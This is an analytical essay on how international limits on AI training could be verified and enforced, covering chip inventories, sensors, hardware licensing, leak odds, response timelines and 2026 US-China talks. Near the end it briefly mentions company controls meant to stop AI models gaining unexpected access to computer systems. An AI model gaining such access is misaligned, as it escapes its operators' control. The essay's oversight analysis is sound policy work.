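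A state can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights, by letting it compute for longer on each problem. OpenAI's o-series models rely partly on this. Limits on training compute don't count this extra computation, and the draft's definition of restricted methods excludes techniques that leave the weights unchanged.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan depends on stopping before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. Once such a model exists, they write, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how developers train them, which would mean more invasive inspection.

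Limits on military use have the same problem. A state could legally own the drones, the chips and the model, and break the agreement with a software update that lets the drones choose their own targets. If it sent the update to 50,000 drones overnight, the violation would reach full scale by morning.

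## Whether a violation of an AI agreement could be detected and answered in time

If a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is dangerous and a state attempts one on 10,000 hidden chips, other states would have about 289 days to find the project, decide what to do and stop it. Better algorithms could cut that to weeks, and a state's misuse of declared chips could leave only days. It is hard to estimate how long detection would take, because international inspectors have never checked a limit on AI training.

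### Where the evidence would come from

A satellite can show that a data centre exists, and an inspector can count the machines inside, but neither can establish what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, starts from the ways a state could cheat. The state could declare its computing falsely, or declare it truthfully and hope that nobody notices a breach in the details. It could also run a secret project, either on chips that inspectors know about or on chips that they don't.

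A cheat needs only one of these routes and will choose the safest, so the system is about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of secret runs at declared sites but only 30 per cent of hidden clusters, the cheat will hide a cluster, and the chance of catching it will be about 30 per cent.

Chip inventories are the main defence against hidden clusters. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several small data centres can share one training run. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory, follow them to their data centres and install cameras to check that they stay there.

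Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a state had declared a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, inspectors who asked to see 300 chosen at random from the register would have a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one that was missing. Some chips would be missing for innocent reasons, such as breakdowns and bad record-keeping, so inspectors would have to follow up. But they can't sample chips that were never on the register. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, and 10,000 is only about one in 400 of those. The first declaration is therefore a weak point, as it was with the SS-20s.

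At declared sites, monitors would have to check the work itself. In one method, the developer records the data and code it used, and a separate cluster that both sides trust re-runs random segments of the work to see whether the results match. This helps to show that a declared run is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. Power meters could help detect other work, because chips that use more electricity than their declared work needs may be doing something undeclared. Devices on the network cables could also sample the data passing between chips.

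Power readings raise the same difficulty as accounting for material at a large plutonium plant. If a country has a million declared chips and the sensors leave 1 per cent of their activity unexplained, that is equivalent to the activity of 10,000 chips, as many as in the hidden cluster.

Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method: restricting how much data can move in and out of each group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The chips could still send text to users, but they could not efficiently join other groups in training a large model. Inspectors would have to guard the hardware but would not need to see any code.

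A secret project also needs people, and some of them may talk. Suppose 200 people know about the hidden cluster and each has a half per cent chance per year of revealing it. Over a run of 289 days, the chance of at least one leak is 55 per cent. If the same 200 people also spent a year building the site, the chance rises to 83 per cent. If better algorithms cut the run to 48 days and the chips are already in place, the chance falls to 12 per cent, or to 3 per cent with only 50 people involved. These rates are invented. As Baker and colleagues point out, the real ones depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and a government can choose them carefully.

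### What inspectors could use today

Baker and colleagues assessed each method for effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, speed of set-up and cost. The table combines their view of which methods are ready with Scher and Thiergart's.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and watching them with cameras | Declared chips that have moved | Possible now, if the host admits inspectors |
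| Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Any kind of violation | Possible now, with uncertain results |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Attempts to join chips together for a large run | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Sealed monitoring processors beside AI chips | What a chip has been doing | One version might take less than two years to design and test |
| Power sensors and network taps | Undeclared work on known chips | Needs new devices, trusted clusters and more research |
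| Security features inside AI chips | A full record of a chip's work | Early versions exist, but a skilled attacker could probably defeat them |

Security features inside the chips would give monitors the clearest view of the computation, because they could record it directly. The UK's AI Security Institute has already used some of these features in a pilot to test AI models confidentially. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand an attack by a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official security certification. Engineers usually cannot repair such flaws after a chip is made, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

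In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led group, Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve fast, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. On those assumptions, they think states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would put special monitoring hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where tests could run without exposing secrets. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, and rate verification of rules on those as "very limited" now and still "limited" after five years.

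Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic. They think states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon. But they assume strong political will, and they rely on physical access to make up for missing technology. They also say the vast majority of the methods need years of research. So the studies differ mainly in their assumptions about how much access governments will grant. Their agreement is also slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Scher co-wrote the Oxford report and Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford and RAND papers.

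All these methods work best against large projects. Baker and colleagues mainly consider the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months, which matches the hidden cluster that would need 289 days to finish. If the computation required fell to a sixteenth, the same cluster would finish in 18 days, and its owner would no longer need months of secrecy. Baker and colleagues accept that monitors probably cannot prevent violations forever at any fixed level of compute. Verification would instead help governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This aim is more modest than Nitze's and will not satisfy anyone who thinks no defence is possible.

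### Six layers, of which three are ready

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. The three that use hardware are security features in the chips, network taps, and power and other sensors. The three that rely on people are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. In a complete version, each layer could by itself check every route to cheating.

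Suppose each of the six layers independently has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret project. The project would then have a 1 in 64 chance of escaping all of them. But the three hardware layers are not ready, and the chance of escaping the other three is 1 in 8.

Even that may be too optimistic, for the same reason as Milburn and Watman's sum for SALT II. A government that keeps its project small and picks loyal staff weakens all three personnel layers at once. If all three are equally likely to have a 20 per cent chance or an 80 per cent chance, the project escapes about 26 per cent of the time. Adding hardware would help partly because a loyal engineer cannot talk a power meter out of its reading. (He might tamper with it, which is why the devices need so much testing.)

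### Starting early or waiting for near-certainty

Baker, the RAND paper's lead author, had argued earlier in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) for building an incomplete verification system for AI first, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. The strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

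Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, although some weaker earlier ones had missed serious violations. The case of the SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe fits this record poorly, because the United States learned about them from East Germany rather than from its own inspectors.

The argument depends on how quickly governments could close the gaps. They greatly strengthened nuclear inspections after Iraq came close to a bomb, but the new inspection agreement was not ready until 1997, six years after the Gulf War. The world could tolerate that failure, but it might not be able to tolerate the first failure of an AI agreement if one hidden run could produce a system dangerous to everyone. Some gaps would also stay open, however worried governments were, until engineers had designed, tested and manufactured the hardware to close them. In 2023 Baker concentrated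 on mechanisms inside chips, but two years later he and his RAND colleagues judged that, without a major effort, these would probably have flaws that nobody could repair. His advice is therefore a good reason to start the engineering now, but not to rely on an early version.

People who fear a single catastrophic training run want much more certainty. Scher and colleagues put verification at the centre of their proposed treaty because they expect the parties to distrust one another. Someone who thinks a hidden run has a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe may want to stop 99 per cent of such runs. Personnel methods that miss one project in eight fall far short of that.

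Baker and colleagues suggest that a government might consider 90 per cent confidence in compliance sufficient. This standard is weaker than it sounds, because a government that sees a 10 per cent chance of a hidden project already has 90 per cent confidence before any inspection. And if, for each of the four routes to cheating, a government is 90 per cent sure that its rival is not using it, and these judgements are independent, it can be only about 66 per cent sure that its rival is not cheating at all.

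Still, demanding near-certainty can leave governments with no agreement. The same project would then be legal, and other states would probably know less about it. Weak verification does the most harm when a government that keeps to the limits believes the verification is strong and stops preparing for a violation, as DeSutter warned about New START. A government that knows the verification is weak can still learn something from it.

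Other sceptics doubt that rival states would admit inspectors or keep their word. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access, intentions and relative advantage could easily upset AI talks between Washington and Beijing. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to apply their own country's laws consistently, let alone a treaty. The post does not treat this as fatal, since international inspectors already work alongside Chinese regulators at civil nuclear plants. This precedent is useful but limited, because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and chooses which plants to open. The inspections therefore do not show how it would treat inspectors looking for something it wanted to hide.

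More access might not settle the matter either. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, but the United States wanted seven. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) notes that both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable, not from seismology.

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects such disputes to be worse for AI. Records of how a laboratory uses its chips can reveal its research schedule and how fast its country could mobilise computing power. A state that fears this will withhold data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement will use that doubt to demand more access. Better analysis of the data may not help, because it reveals more secrets as well as more violations. Daley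 wants methods that let the inspected state confirm what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, but he admits nobody knows whether they would work against a hostile government.

### Stopping the run

Baker and colleagues list several ways to respond to a serious violation, including matching it, imposing sanctions or export controls, withdrawing security guarantees, and launching cyber or military attacks. They hope the threat of these responses would be enough, since carrying out any of them would harm both sides.

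A state that resumes AI development may offset its rival's lead, but it adds to any shared danger. If each training run has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a second run raises the risk to about 2 per cent, and a race of ten runs to nearly 10 per cent.

A training run would probably finish before sanctions hurt the violator. Export controls can delay a violator's next project, but they leave it with the chips it already has. The United States has also used up part of this threat by tightening China's access to advanced chips again in November 2026, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy, as it tried to build up its own supply. He thought China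 was probably many years behind. If China learns to manage without American chips, it will have less to lose from further controls.

A cyberattack or an air strike could be fast enough, but the attacker would have to know where the chips were, and the violator might strike back. The attacker would also need good evidence. Suppose a government sees a 5 per cent chance that a suspicious site contains a secret project, and its monitoring system flags 90 per cent of real projects and 5 per cent of innocent sites. If the system flags this site, the chance that the project is real is about 49 per cent, so a government that attacked on every such alarm would hit an innocent site about half the time. A second, independent alarm of the same quality would raise the chance to about 94 per cent, but a real project would continue while the government waited for it.

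Governments can take milder steps on weaker evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then carrying out a focused investigation, demanding more intrusive checks, demanding a temporary pause of the suspect chips, and imposing partial penalties. The pause looks the most useful, because it halts progress towards a significant violation while governments argue about the evidence. If the suspicion is wrong, the accused state loses only some computing time. New START similarly froze missile movements before an inspection. A state could refuse to pause its chips, but the agreement could define that refusal as a violation.

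Hardware might one day make the pause automatic. Chips could slow down unless they held a current licence, which monitors would renew after checking records of the chips' use. If licences lasted a week, chips hidden from monitors would become nearly useless within a week, without any government having to decide. But the chips would have to resist tampering, and older chips would lack the licensing mechanism. A rival that controlled the licences could also switch off a country's AI in a crisis, so Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown.

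Until such hardware exists, decision time may be the easiest delay to shorten. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors follow it. They would also agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. Daley argues that a system that finds a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", so he wants checks during training and a quick procedure for challenges.

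The rough calculation in the table uses invented response times to illustrate how much time advance agreement could save. A government without a plan takes 30 days to decide and 14 days to stop the run, while a government with a plan takes 3 days to decide and 2 days to stop it.

| Violation | Time to significance | Detection needed, without a plan | Detection needed, with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
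| 10,000 hidden chips | 289 days | Before day 245 | Before day 284 |
| The same chips, if the run needs a sixth of the compute | 48 days | Before day 4 | Before day 43 |
| 100,000 declared chips, diverted | 29 days | Impossible | Before day 24 |
| The diverted chips, if the run needs a sixth of the compute | 5 days | Impossible | Impossible |

Planning makes little difference for the slowest violation and cannot help with the fastest, but for the two in between it matters more than any likely improvement in sensors. It might also have helped with START and New START, for which officials gave no public threshold for a response.

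Daley's proposal leaves the hardest parts to the negotiators. He gives no figure for a significant breach, and he asks but does not answer how large a secret run monitors must be able to find and how quickly. His examples of consequences are closer inspection and a suspension of market access, and neither would stop a run within two days. The faster column in the table assumes that the violator obeys an order to pause or that someone else can cut off its chips. His bargain also assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, because a country that thinks it is about to win outright has no reason to warn its rival.

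### Danger and verification in 31 treaties

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, tests whether governments insist on the strictest verification for the most dangerous weapons. It uses 31 arms control agreements from the database of the Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. It scores each agreement from 0 to 100 based on the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, the inspectors' independence, whether inspections happened automatically, the provisions for national technical means, and how much of a weapon's life the checks covered.

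Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights over other members | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
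| Seabed Treaty, on weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Biological weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, yet the convention that bans them scored about as low for verification as the treaty that keeps Antarctica demilitarised. The Open Skies Treaty scored above the average for high-risk weapons. Wan, Miars and colleagues conclude that the politics of the negotiations explains these cases better than the danger does. They think American and Soviet negotiators obtained strong verification because both sides were equally interested in demanding it and equally able to do so. That explanation fits the missile treaties but not the Iran deal, under which only Iran accepted the nuclear limits and the inspections.

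The comparison came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026, and its authors chose the weight of each factor. It also measures a treaty's provisions, not how likely monitors were to catch a violation or how soon. START and New START are less than two points apart, although American critics thought New START's verification was much weaker. The exact scores therefore deserve little trust. The low score for biological weapons is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that fear of AI may not produce strong verification by itself.

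Biological weapons were also technically hard to check. Daley points out that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the plant around it may be full of commercial secrets. A missile silo is easy to see and has one purpose. A large training cluster is nearly as easy to see, but the activity inside it is as ambiguous as a fermenter's. Wan, Miars and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely mostly on reporting and on checks triggered by particular events, because deep access to models and data would be much harder to obtain.

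In a companion article, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. They count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. They suggest that countries that want limits on autonomous weapons should go ahead without the great powers, as 111 signatories did when they banned cluster munitions. This might establish a norm against certain weapons, but it would do much less for a limit on training compute, which fails if the countries with most of the chips stay out.

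### What governments and laboratories have accepted

By early December 2026 the United States and China had announced talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but no limits on training or chips. According to the Asia Society, China presented the talks as a formal result of the May summit in Beijing, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. In September the two governments agreed to hold, by November, what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

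Bessent described the agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, and he said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Such a channel could help a government decide faster, because it could ask about anything odd at once. It would do little to help detect a deliberate violation, since the violator would have no reason to report it.

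Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific countries that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Such regulation would presumably include an international inspectorate for AI training.

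The day after the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. AsiaOne reports that he mentioned other safeguards but not how either side would check them. This is close to the kind of rule that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify. An officer who approves every attack a computer proposes may look the same from outside as a computer that attacks by itself, and the records that would show the difference are among those an army would be least willing to share. The agreement may still be worth having as a statement of policy. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

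Outside checks have more support elsewhere. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in a letter to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes the letter in a report that urges Washington to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

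Some researchers in the US and China are already working together on verification. On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) set out approaches based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing before the two governments could agree on arrangements.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have accepted some domestic checks by signing an accord with the White House, and they met officials on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of its models. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. One purpose of the controls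 is to stop models from gaining access to computer systems in unexpected ways.

These measures address how a company's models behave, not whether a country has exceeded a limit. The auditors and their records could still become part of the incomplete system that Baker recommended if the government later gave foreign inspectors access to them. Until then, they offer other countries little assurance. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, points out that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Beijing is unlikely to see an auditor hired by an American laboratory as external.
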